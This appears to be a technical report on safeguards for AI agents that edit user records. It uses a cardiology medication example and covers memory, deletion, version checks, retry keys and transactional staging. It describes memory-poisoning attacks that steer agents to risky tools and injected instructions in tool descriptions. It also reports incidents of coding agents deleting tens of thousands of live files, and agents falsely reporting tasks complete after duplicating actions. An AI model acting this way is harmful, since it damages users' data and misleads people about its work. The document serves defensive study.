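SAFE-Mem makes 18% to 20% more model calls than an undefended memory. It also relies on a model to decide what kind of claim each request needs. When that model was GPT-5.6-terra, it agreed with human judges 94.0% of the time on whether a description was enough. If someone persuades a user to save a false claim, the claim carries the user's authority. A forged dose in a letter also remains a valid answer when someone asks what the letter said.

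### How memories change tool choice

A saved memory can also influence what an agent does. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 36 tools from each of two agent-building toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. They gave each tool a safe and a risky version, planted a memory that favoured the risky one, cleared the conversation, and then gave the agent an ordinary task.

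Agents with a harmful planted memory chose the risky version in 97.2% to 100% of trials, while agents with no planted memory or a harmless one never did. Planted memories also made agents carry out steps in an unsafe order, such as making a transfer before the required audit, in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. Correcting the agent in conversation did not help for long, because the agent retrieved the same memory in later tasks and went back to the risky tool in every trial.

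The agents' standing instructions favoured the attack by telling them to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines. Removing that instruction made little difference, and at least 94.4% of attacks still succeeded. Summarising material before saving it kept over a third of the planted memories out of storage, but every one that was saved still changed the agent's choice.

Xu and colleagues then tried separating memories by role, with system rules in one store and user preferences in another. In a further version, they also instructed the model that rules outrank preferences. The table shows how often agents chose the risky tool:

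| Toolkit and model | One store | Separate stores | Separate stores and priority for rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

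Separation alone usually helped little. The priority instruction greatly helped GPT-5 mini but did nothing for Gemini 2.5 Flash on LlamaIndex. When the defence failed, the model had usually read both the rule and the preference, then followed the preference, which was worded more forcefully. Newer models may do better, but a permission check that refuses the risky tool would work whatever the memory contained. The check wouldn't help where both choices are permitted, such as two pharmacies that the user could order from. In those cases, the record of who expressed the preference matters most.

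### What Claude and ChatGPT save

According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude leaves sensitive topics such as health, ethnicity, religion and politics out of memory by default. If the user turns these topics on, a notice appears each time Claude saves something sensitive. Claude never saves certain details, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, and tells the user when it can't save something for this reason.

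One setting covers all the sensitive topics, so someone who wants Claude to remember a peanut allergy must also let it remember their politics. If the user's mobile app is too old to display the notice, Claude fails closed and doesn't save the sensitive item. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved.

Users can read, edit and delete everything Claude remembers in a list of topics. They may need to check the list for errors, because Anthropic promises notices only for sensitive topics. Users might not be notified, for example, if Claude wrongly saved that they prefer mornings. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT tells users whenever it saves or updates a memory, and that its training discourages it from saving health details unless the user asks. However, chats that use its health feature can create memories.

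Anthropic has also loosened the separation between projects and other chats since August. By November, Claude could use a project's memories in chats outside it by default. Users who want to keep a project fully separate have to turn off a setting called "Use account memory".

### What deletion has to reach

Deleting a conversation doesn't remove the memories Claude made from it, and the same can be true of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* advises users to delete the saved memory and the original chat, and to remove the information from the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the source information. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

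Summaries can retain information after the original message is deleted. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an agent a secret code, having the system summarise its records, and deleting the original message. A single question recovered the code in about two-thirds of cases. Removing every summary that drew on the message, and rebuilding it from the remaining records where possible, stopped all recovery in the settings tested. This worked because the system had a complete record of which messages had gone into each summary, so attaching sources when saving information also makes it possible to delete that information later.

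Copies of deleted data can also survive in backups, search indexes and unused parts of a database. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane found in *Forget the Lineage* (2026) that mem0's delete operation wrote the old text into a history table. In their main test, someone with all the stored files and current encryption keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion.

Linera encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model read when writing it. Once the system destroys the original message's key, every memory derived from that message becomes unreadable, even in old backups, so nobody has to find the copies. Linera's developers recovered none of the secrets when they tested it.

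The price is that useful memories disappear as well. If the user deletes a random share *p* of their messages, and the model read *f* messages to write a given memory, then:

```
chance that the memory survives ≈ (1 − p)^f
```

When a user deletes 1% of messages, a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 37% for one written from 100 messages. In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The system can rebuild lost memories from the surviving messages, but this takes more model calls.

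Deleting a record and everything derived from it doesn't remove what a reader can work out from the remaining records. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 secrets in long conversations, along with other messages that revealed each secret only when combined. After they deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from them, a model given the remaining evidence could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and model. Having a model choose ten more messages to delete reduced this to between 39% and 76%.

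If the cardiology patient asks the assistant to forget the atrial fibrillation diagnosis, the records of the appointments and the bisoprolol may still suggest a heart condition. The patient probably wants to keep those records, so the assistant should explain which ones remain and let the patient choose whether to delete them, instead of only reporting that it has forgotten the diagnosis.

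## Checking a single change before it is saved

A wrong memory mostly affects what the assistant does next, but a pharmacist may also act on a wrong entry in the medication list. The runtime can apply a series of checks to a change in such a record before saving it. Chang and Geng's theorem guarantees only that saved changes satisfy the rules, so the user's protection depends on what these checks cover.

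### A dose of 50 mg

Suppose the model misreads the clinic's letter and proposes 50 mg of bisoprolol instead of 5 mg:

| Field | Before | Proposed | Clinic's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Bisoprolol | Bisoprolol | Bisoprolol |
| Dose | 2.5 mg | **50 mg** | 5 mg |
| Frequency | Once a day | Once a day | Once a day |
| Version of the entry | 23 | 24, if saved | |

The runtime works down this list of checks and stops at the first failure:

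| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses | The proposed 50 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format | A dose without a unit | A wrong number with a unit | Passes |
| Existing target | An entry number the model made up | The entry for a different medicine | Passes |
| Allowed values | A dose of 5,000 mg | 10 mg instead of 5 mg | Passes if the limit is 1,000 mg |
| Invariants | A second current dose of bisoprolol | A single dose that is wrong | Passes |
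| Agreement with the source | A dose that differs from the letter's | A mistake in the letter | **Fails** |
| Current version | A change based on an old copy of the entry | A misreading of the letter | Would pass |
| Size of effect | A change to every medicine on the list | A wrong change to one medicine | Would pass |
| Duplicate request | A second booking of the same appointment | One booking for the wrong day | Would pass |

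The format check is the easiest to add because some AI services can force a model's output into a fixed structure. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP01 Design agents for specific and atomic tasks*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends this but also tells developers to test whether the content is correct. In this example, the change would pass the format check even though the dose is ten times too high.

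Trying to update a record that doesn't exist doesn't always cause an error. Under FHIR, HL7's health-record standard and the basis for SMART on FHIR, servers may create a new record instead. An update can also bring back a deleted record. Without a check that the record still exists, the assistant could restore a medicine that the user's doctor had removed from the list.

Which errors the allowed-values check catches depends on how specific the limit is. A limit of 1,000 mg for all tablets would accept a 50 mg dose of bisoprolol. A limit for bisoprolol alone, say 20 mg, would reject that dose but still accept 10 mg. Tighter limits catch more errors but also block more unusual but correct prescriptions, so it may be better to ask the user about a dose just above the limit than to reject it.

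### Comparing the change with the letter

The code has to compare the proposed dose with the dose that the letter gives for bisoprolol. Simply searching the letter for the proposed dose can let an error through. A search for "50 mg" succeeds if the letter lists another medicine at that dose, and a search for "5 mg" can match the end of "2.5 mg". The comparison is easy if the clinic sends a structured record with the letter. If it sends only text, a model usually has to extract the dose first.

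*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a deterministic version of this check. The check treats a value as unverifiable if its source is unknown or untrusted, or if the source the model cites doesn't contain it. It covers values from a limited pool, such as recipients and account numbers, but not free text such as the body of a message. It could therefore help verify the address on an email to the clinic, but not the email's content.

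A second model can read the letter independently. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) describes a method in which a model must work out what a value should be before it sees the proposed one. It must also quote the source text or report that the context doesn't settle the question. The order matters because a reviewer that has already seen "50 mg" might read the letter with that number in mind. The runtime can then compare the two doses and, if they differ, ask the user. However, both models may misread a blurred scan of the letter in the same way.

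She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, tested a broader check called ProvenanceGuard. It uses a language model to examine three things before each tool call:

- whether the tool suits the request
- whether each value comes from the request or an earlier result
- whether the request has only one reasonable interpretation

For example, if a user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel and it tries to send Daniel money, the tool is wrong.

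In tests with 11 models, ProvenanceGuard misjudged fewer of the actions that departed from the user's intent than an AI reviewer that judged each action directly. Its average error rate on these actions was 2.1%, compared with the reviewer's 44.3%, in a collection of tests called Agent-SafetyBench. In WorkBench, a collection of office tasks, it was 18.7%, compared with 32.4%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer of the successful WorkBench tasks (13.0%, compared with 31.2%). But it still misjudged almost a fifth of the bad actions in WorkBench, whose tasks are the most like a personal assistant's, so developers should compare values in code wherever they can.

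### An error that passes every check

Suppose the letter instead says to raise bisoprolol to 5 mg if the user's blood pressure is still high in two weeks. The model omits the condition and proposes 5 mg from today. The format is valid, the entry exists, the dose is within the limit, and bisoprolol still has exactly one current dose. The letter gives 5 mg for bisoprolol, nobody else has edited the entry, and the change affects one medicine once. The change passes all these checks, so the runtime saves it and the list shows the wrong current dose.

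A developer could add a start date to each entry and compare that with the letter, but the next letter may contain a condition that no field covers. An AI reviewer might flag the word "if". The runtime can also show the user the full sentence from the letter beside the proposed change, which makes the condition hard to miss. None of these checks can catch a wrong dose that the cardiologist typed in the letter.

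### When someone else changes the record first

The assistant may read the letter correctly and still damage the list, because the list can change while the model is working:

```
10:00   The runtime reads the bisoprolol entry:   current, 2.5 mg
10:01   A pharmacist edits the entry:             stopped, 2.5 mg
10:02   The runtime saves the assistant's copy:   current, 5 mg
```

The assistant's update overwrites the pharmacist's decision and puts bisoprolol back on the list at twice the dose. Programmers call this a *lost update*. It can happen even though the assistant meant to change only the dose, because a FHIR update generally replaces the whole record.

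The usual remedy is a *conditional write*, which takes effect only if the record is still in an expected state. A FHIR server that supports versions gives each record a version number and changes it with every update. The server sends the number along with the record, in a line called an ETag, and the runtime quotes it when it saves the change:

```
PUT MedicationStatement/347
If-Match: W/"23"

if the entry is still at version 23:   save the change
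otherwise:                             refuse with error 412
```

In the example, the pharmacist's edit has already moved the entry to version 24, so the server refuses the assistant's change. The runtime can then fetch the entry again and show the model that the pharmacist has stopped the medicine.

HL7 recommends that servers support versions but doesn't require it, because many existing systems can't easily add them. Developers can check in advance what a server supports by reading the statement it publishes. Some operators are stricter. On the systems covered by its guide *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API*, England's National Health Service rejects any update without a version number. Google's cloud service for health records refuses an update with an outdated number, according to *Prevent FHIR resource conflicts using ETags*.

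A server may also accept the version number and then ignore it. A bug report on GitHub describes a FHIR server that did this whenever several updates arrived in one transaction, so people could lose updates without seeing an error. Developers can test for this by sending an old version number and checking that the server refuses the change.

Waiting for the user's approval gives the record more time to change. The developer dennispatterson raised this problem in *Issue #452 Managing resource contention* (2018), which concerned software that suggests changes to doctors. The suggestions carried no version number, so an edit made to the record before the doctor accepted one could go unnoticed. If the assistant proposes a new dose in the evening and the user approves it the next morning, the runtime should submit the change with the version number it read in the evening, because a newly fetched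 number would hide any change made overnight.

### Harmful and harmless changes

A version check also refuses the assistant's change if the pharmacist has only corrected the spelling of a note. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures these unnecessary refusals with ShiftGuard, a test covering 16 operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job or approving a data snapshot for use. For each operation, the test pairs changes that make the agent's action unsafe with similar changes that don't. For example, a snapshot becomes unsafe to approve if it fails validation, but not if it gets a new audit number. Both changes move the snapshot from version 17 to version 18.

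Zheng and colleagues ran these operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and timed the other change to arrive at the worst possible moment. They tested each method on 3,520 scripted decisions, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change:

| Method | Unsafe writes, of all decisions | Needless refusals, of harmless changes | Safe completions, of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
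| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Refuse if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Refuse if this record's version has changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Test the action's safety conditions during the write | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

In tests where a harmful change arrived between the check and the write, checking first was no better than not checking at all. When changes were timed randomly, checking and writing separately led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, so the gap between the two steps is usually short. A single database command that both checks and writes removes the gap, and took a fifth of a millisecond in the tests.

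The last method in the table performed best because it checks only the facts the change depends on. For bisoprolol, the command might be to change the dose to 5 mg if the entry is still current and the dose is still 2.5 mg. It would succeed if only the note had been corrected, but fail if the pharmacist had stopped the medicine. The command must change only the dose, because replacing the whole entry would undo the correction to the note.

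This method protects only against dangers that somebody has written into the conditions. Zheng and colleagues tried five that the conditions did not cover, including an approval that expired just before the agent used it, and the method allowed the unsafe action every time. A version check stopped three of the five. It missed the other two because the important change was in a different table, so the record's own version stayed the same. It would likewise miss a new prescription for a medicine that interacts with bisoprolol if the doctor did not change the bisoprolol entry.

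Zheng and colleagues tested a repair for one of these cases, in which a program deletes a file that another job has just started to use. Checking the other table for such jobs worked if the job was already recorded there, but failed in all 100 trials in which the two operations overlapped. Making both programs take the same lock before acting prevented every unsafe deletion.

A version check is probably the better default for a medication list, even though it came second in these tests. Few people edit the same entry within minutes of each other, and after a needless refusal the assistant usually only has to read the entry again. But on busier records, with 16 programs constantly making changes, the version check's needless refusals rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes grew from 10% to 70%.

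The runtime, not the model, should supply the version number. Zheng and colleagues also replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open models. When the check used the version number the model had written, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when it used the number the runtime had recorded. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had been shown. If the model writes 24 after reading version 23, and the pharmacist's edit then moves the entry to 24, the check passes even though the model hasn't read that edit.

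What the runtime tells the model after a refusal affects what the model does next. In the cases where repeating the action would have been unsafe, models tried it again at these rates:

| What the model learned | Tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
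| Which condition had failed, and the value that caused it | 1.6% |

The runtime can refuse each new attempt, but a clear message such as "the pharmacist stopped this medicine at 10:01" makes a pointless retry much less likely. The models tested were all small, and larger ones may need less help.

### Limiting how much one change can affect

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer available, but TechRadar (*‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, 2026) and several other outlets described it.

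According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer asked an AI coding agent to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. In the last, the agent had to rebuild a test folder containing 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but point to other locations, in this case the live files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent treated the junctions as real folders and followed them. Developpez's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the deletion to a cleanup script the agent had written. About 55,550 files were deleted, but only about 7,300 should have been. The lost files included the project's local version history, so recovery would have required a backup kept elsewhere.

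A tool for deleting files could apply two checks:

```
list every file that the deletion would reach

for each file on the list:
    real = its location after following all links
    if real is outside the test folder:   refuse the whole deletion

if the list is longer than the limit:     ask the user
otherwise:                                delete only the files on the list
```

The check on real locations would have blocked the deletion as soon as it reached a live file. The check serves the same purpose as resolving ".." in a file path before deciding whether an agent may read the file.

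The limit can stop a bad deletion that the first check misses because of a bug. A limit of 10,000 files would have allowed the intended 7,300 deletions and blocked 55,550, provided the count also followed the junctions. If the count had treated each junction as a single item, the total would have been roughly the expected number and stayed under the limit. The runtime also has to count before deleting anything. If it had counted during the deletion, the agent would have deleted 10,000 files in about 20 seconds before the limit stopped it, and some of those files could have been live.

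The runtime should count deletions across the whole task, because an agent can stay within a per-call limit by deleting 48,000 files one at a time. This count can miss deletions made by the agent's own script, since the runtime may receive only the command that starts the script, with no list of files. A developer can offer a narrow deletion tool instead, or have the operating system prevent scripts from changing anything outside the test folder.

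OpenAI's coding agent has made a similar mistake. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex. Most commonly, the user had given Codex full access without protections, and the model tried to change the setting that stores the home folder's location so that it pointed to a temporary folder, but deleted the home folder by mistake. A command that names only the setting can look harmless, so the check needs the folder's actual location.

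The same checks work for a calendar. If the user says "Clear Thursday for it" and the model proposes deleting the day's other entries, a limit of one deletion at a time makes the runtime check with the user first. FHIR carries a similar risk because an app can request that a server delete whatever matches a search. If several records match, the HL7 standard allows the server either to delete them all or to reject the request. The assistant's runtime should look up the matches itself and delete one record by its identifier.

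### Preventing the same action from happening twice

If the runtime asks the clinic's booking system for an appointment on Thursday 18 March and gets no answer, the request may have failed, may still be in progress, or may have succeeded without the booking being visible yet (*RetryBench*, 2026). Trying again completes the task in the first case but creates a second appointment in the other two.

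Some actions are safe to repeat. If the recorded bisoprolol dose is 2.5 mg, a request to set it to 5 mg gives the same result even if it runs twice, whereas a request to add 2.5 mg would raise the dose to 7.5 mg if it ran twice. Tools should therefore set values rather than adjust them where possible. This isn't an option for bookings and emails, because each request normally creates a new one.

An agent can reduce the risk of a duplicate by looking for the appointment before trying again. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this and other approaches in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, including mail and billing. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, leading models instructed to act exactly once almost always checked first, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in progress, they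 found nothing, tried again, and duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs.

Li proves that better checking can't solve this in general. A booking request might be lost for good, or it might take effect two hours later. For those two hours, every search finds no appointment in either case. An agent that retries a lost request during that time will also retry a delayed one, and the user will end up with two appointments. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

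A *retry key*, which programmers call an idempotency key, avoids the need to know what happened:

1. The runtime creates a key for this booking and stores it before sending the request.
2. The booking system saves the key with the appointment.
3. If no answer arrives, the runtime sends the request again with the same key.
4. The booking system recognises the key and returns the original result, or makes the booking if the first request never arrived.

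When Li made every service support such keys, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. In each remaining case, the agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the retry. When the runtime attached the keys, 99% of runs completed the task without duplicates.

A model is a poor source of idempotency keys, which identify repeated requests, because it may generate a new key each time it works through a step again. An engineer's blog, tianpan.co (2026), describes an agent that charged a customer three times with three different keys. The payment service worked properly, but because the keys differed, it treated one intended charge as three.

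One way for the runtime to build a key is to derive it from the details of the action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. AWS also recommends deriving keys from an operation's inputs. This works for a booking with fixed details, but if the model rewords an email before the retry, the key changes. A retry that falls into the next block of time also gets a new key.

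tianpan.co instead builds the key from the user's request and the logical step, such as "book the cardiology appointment". The key then stays the same even if the model rewrites the call. It needs a safeguard against the model changing something important, such as the date. The billing service in Li's tests, which copies the payment company Stripe, rejects a repeated key if the details of the request are different. The runtime can resend the stored request word for word to avoid such a conflict.

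Keys can also block an action the user wants. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes each key from selected fields and, by default, returns the first result for any repeat within 24 hours. If a user deliberately sends the same reminder to a relative twice in one day, a key based on the recipient and the text would block the second message. A key that identifies the user's request would allow both messages.

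Retry keys also have to work with version checks. Suppose the server saves the 5 mg dose and moves the entry to version 24, but its reply gets lost. The retry still includes version 23, so a version check would reject it, and the runtime would handle the rejection as if somebody else had edited the entry. The server should look up the retry key before checking the version and, if the key is already recorded as successful, return the original success response.

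Some services don't accept retry keys. FHIR has a related feature that creates a record only if no matching one exists, but servers don't have to support it. Without either, the runtime can check whether the first request worked before trying again, but this can still create a duplicate if the first request is slow. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. If the runtime can't determine whether the clinic received the booking, it should tell the user, who can phone the clinic.

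## Checking a whole task before its changes take effect

A task can go wrong even if the runtime handles every change correctly. Suppose the assistant moves the cardiology appointment in the user's calendar from 9 March to Thursday 18 March, then tries to email the clinic to accept the new time. The calendar change passes its checks, so the runtime saves it. But the service that verifies the clinic's address is offline, so the runtime blocks the email. The calendar now shows 18 March, while the clinic still expects the user on 9 March. The user misses the first appointment, and the clinic may have given the 18 March slot to another patient.

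Limits on spending can fail in a similar way. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. It books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, and both bookings succeed, for a total of €1,600. The agent cancels the hotel, but the user still has to pay for the non-refundable flight. *Trident* (2026) mentions several payments that each stay under a cap but together exceed it.

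### Borrowing from databases

If a bank's computer fails after taking £100 from one account and before adding it to another, the money disappears. Databases prevent this with a *transaction*, a group of changes that take effect all together or not at all. Until the database commits the transaction, other users normally see the old balances. If any step fails, the database *rolls back* the transaction, restoring the old values.

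The assistant can't open one database transaction for its task, because the user's calendar and the clinic's mailbox belong to different systems. The runtime has to build something similar. It makes local changes in a temporary copy of the records and puts outgoing messages in a queue:

1. The model requests the new appointment time. The runtime changes the temporary copy. If the agent reads the calendar again, it sees 18 March, while the user still sees 9 March.
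2. The model requests an email to the clinic. The runtime queues the message and tells the model that it has not gone out yet.
3. The runtime checks the calendar entry and the email together, including whether they give the same date.
4. If both pass, the runtime saves the entry and sends the email. If either fails, it drops both and tells the user.

When the runtime refuses the email, the calendar therefore stays at 9 March, in agreement with the clinic.

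A developer has to decide which changes belong in one transaction. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime of this kind and recommends limiting each transaction to the smallest group of changes that must succeed or fail together. The new bisoprolol dose and the appointment belong in separate transactions, because the cardiologist has raised the dose whether or not the clinic receives the email. The runtime can check both at the same time, but an email failure shouldn't keep the old dose on the list.

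Staging can also reveal effects that aren't specified in the tool call. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an agent updates an invoice, and a hidden trigger (code that a database runs automatically after a change) adds a row to a notifications table. The runtime holds both writes, finds that nobody approved the second, and rolls back both. This requires a database that lets the runtime inspect changes before they take effect.

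### Why a sent email can't be rolled back

Rollback restores old values only in storage that the runtime controls, so it can't undo a sent email. A receptionist at the clinic may read the email and give the 9 March slot to another patient. A second email can explain the mistake, but the slot may already be taken. *AgentRewind* (2026), which describes a system for returning an agent's files to an earlier state, lists network requests and calls to outside services among the things that a rewind can't undo.

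Mohammadi and colleagues measured how much the queue helps. They set up 500 trials in which an agent had to abandon its task, so its message should never have gone out:

| Method | Messages wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Act at once and try to undo the effects later | 400 |
| Restore an earlier state and run again | 200 |
| Atomix, with the message held until commit | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool misclassified | 300 |

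Every method delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of trials where sending was correct. Two older techniques also stopped every wrong message, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Atomix holds a message only if somebody has classified the tool as irreversible, and the descriptions that come with tools are little help in classifying them. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol. The protocol has fields for declaring a tool read-only or destructive, but none for whether a runtime can stage or undo its effects. 26% of the tools came with no declarations. A cautious runtime would queue the actions of any tool that nobody has classified.

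Some messages can't wait until the end of the task. If the assistant has to ask the clinic which times are free, it can't continue until the clinic replies. The developer then has to make sending the question a separate task and start a new transaction when the answer arrives.

A queue also can't guarantee that two messages go out together. If the assistant writes to both the clinic and the user's manager, the runtime has to send one email first, and a failure right after that leaves the other unsent. Mohammadi and colleagues, like Trofimov and Novikov, conclude that a runtime can't solve this alone, because the receiving services would have to take part in the transaction, and ordinary mail servers don't. With a single email, the runtime can save the calendar entry first and send the message last. If sending definitely fails, it can restore the entry.

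### How Cordon decides

Cordon, a runtime that Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built for agents that use tools, works in three phases. In the *prepare* phase, it makes local changes in a temporary copy, queues outgoing actions, and records which earlier results each new result came from. In the *validate* phase, it tests all of this together. It then either *commits*, saving the local changes and releasing the approved messages, or *aborts*, discarding both. It can commit a task *T* only under this condition:

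```
commit(T) only if   valid(T, C)
              and   staged(E)
              and   recoverable(W, D)
```

*C* combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy as they stand at that moment. *E* is the set of outgoing actions, *W* the local writes and *D* the local deletions. The whole task must satisfy *C*, every outgoing action must still be in the queue, and Cordon must still be able to undo every local change. If the user withdraws the permission to email the clinic while the message is waiting, the task no longer satisfies *C*, and the calendar entry stays as it was.

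Nine rules define a valid task. One prevents secrets from reaching an unauthorised recipient, even in a summary, and works much like the privacy labels in FIDES. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent summarises logs containing a secret key and prepares a message to its team, and Cordon's records connect the message to the key. Another rule limits a user's approval to one action, one recipient and one period of time.

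Before it commits, Cordon records everything it is about to do. If the computer crashes halfway, Cordon can finish or undo the local changes. It doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

### What Cordon's tests cover

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which included leaking secrets, writing to protected settings and deleting large numbers of files. An unprotected agent did the harm in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 cases, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 before anything took effect.

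The comparison favours Cordon. Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves and used Cordon's own rules to define a violation, so the test partly measured whether Cordon enforces those rules. They paired nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, so each defence faced only five cases. The defences imitated general approaches rather than real products, and the results don't show how well several would work together. All the runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and none of the five risks resembles the cardiology failure, in which a harmless email fails and leaves the calendar wrong.

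In separate tests of failed tasks, Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back. The agent could then continue in all 15 trials, compared with 12 for the best method based on Git, a program for keeping earlier versions of files. These trials covered files but not messages.

According to Chen and colleagues, Cordon shortened the average task by 24.6% to 27.9%, excluding time spent waiting for approval. With waiting included, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when the test setup approved every request and 23.6 seconds when it rejected every request. Rejections save time partly because they cut a harmful task short. All 45 workflows were risky, so these figures don't measure how much Cordon would slow down ordinary work. Cordon didn't make agents worse at completing harmless tasks. On two collections of such tasks, agents scored 90%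 and 100% with Cordon, and 87.5% and 100% without it.

Cordon can stage only what passes through it. Chen and colleagues exclude unsupported plugins and tools whose effects Cordon can't observe. For these, it can at best record what happened.

### Transactions that check the quality of an answer

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, also start from databases, but they mainly want agents to give better and more consistent answers. They adapt the four traditional guarantees of a database transaction, known together as ACID:

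| Guarantee | Meaning for an agent |
|---|---|
| Atomicity | Effects become visible only if all the required steps succeed; otherwise the system undoes or compensates for those it can |
| Consistency | The result fits the task and the evidence, even if the steps differ between runs |
| Isolation | Agents working at the same time don't spoil each other's results |
| Durability | Accepted results and the evidence for them survive a failure |

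The ACID-Agent system analyses data in short cycles. In each cycle, the agent explores the data, runs code and validates the outcome, and the system keeps only validated results. Validation relies partly on a small language model, which estimates how likely the agent's code is with and without the evidence in the prompt. If the evidence makes little difference, the system infers that the code isn't based on it and has the agent try again, up to twice.

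On 104 data-science tasks using the model Qwen3.5, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and the coding agent Claude Code scored 64.0%. With GLM-5.2, ACID-Agent's lead was smaller, 77.4% to 74.2%, at about five times the cost. In one group of tasks, the typical variation between runs fell from 30.9 to 18.6 points. Sun and colleagues measured correct answers, not harmful changes prevented, so their results can't be ranked against Cordon's. The confidence test also can't replace a rule that compares the email's date with the calendar's, because a model can be confident and wrong.

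When ACID-Agent let failed attempts remain in its workspace and memory, its score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. If a personal assistant's runtime drops the new appointment, it should also notify the model. Otherwise the assistant may read its earlier tool call and tell the user that the appointment has moved.

### Checking the plan before anything runs

Staging checks the result after the agent has acted, whereas *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes checking the plan first. As in CaMeL, the model writes a small program of tool calls before it sees any of the data. A verifier then checks the program against stated rules, and the runtime executes it only if it passes.

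One of Meijer's rules forbids any program that could put the contents of fetched mail into the body of an email to an address outside the company. Suppose someone plants an instruction in the mail tool's description to send summaries to an outsider. The model may include that step in its program, but the verifier detects the violation and rejects the program before the agent opens any mail.

The rules also have to cover what should stay the same. In another of Meijer's examples, a user asks for the deletion of two text files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model writes a program that deletes every text file. If the rule requires only that the two files be gone afterwards, the program passes. Meijer adds a *frame condition*, which requires everything else to remain unchanged. For the cardiology task, the rules might be:

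```
after the task:
    the cardiology appointment is on 18 March
    every other calendar entry is the same as before
```

A task involving several services may still need rollback after verification, because a verified program can move the appointment and then fail because the mail server is down. Meijer's claim that verification removes the need for rollback, because unsafe programs never run, is therefore too strong for such tasks. Meijer also accepts that some checks have to happen while the program runs, and gives no measurements of how well agents work this way. Both the article and a conference talk, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (Meijer, 2026), call for agents to supply a formal proof that their planned actions are safe.

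*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a similar design. The model writes a plan with branches, like a flowchart. The proof checker Dafny then tests whether each tool call meets the tool's requirements, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path through it obeys the rules. If the plan fails, the model can revise it up to eight times. While the agent works, a separate monitor checks every call and blocks those that break a rule.

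A plan check can require something to happen later, which a check on one call can't do. One rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing to it. A similar rule for the assistant could require every path that moves an appointment to also email the clinic. That would catch a plan that leaves out the email, but not a mail server that fails to send it.

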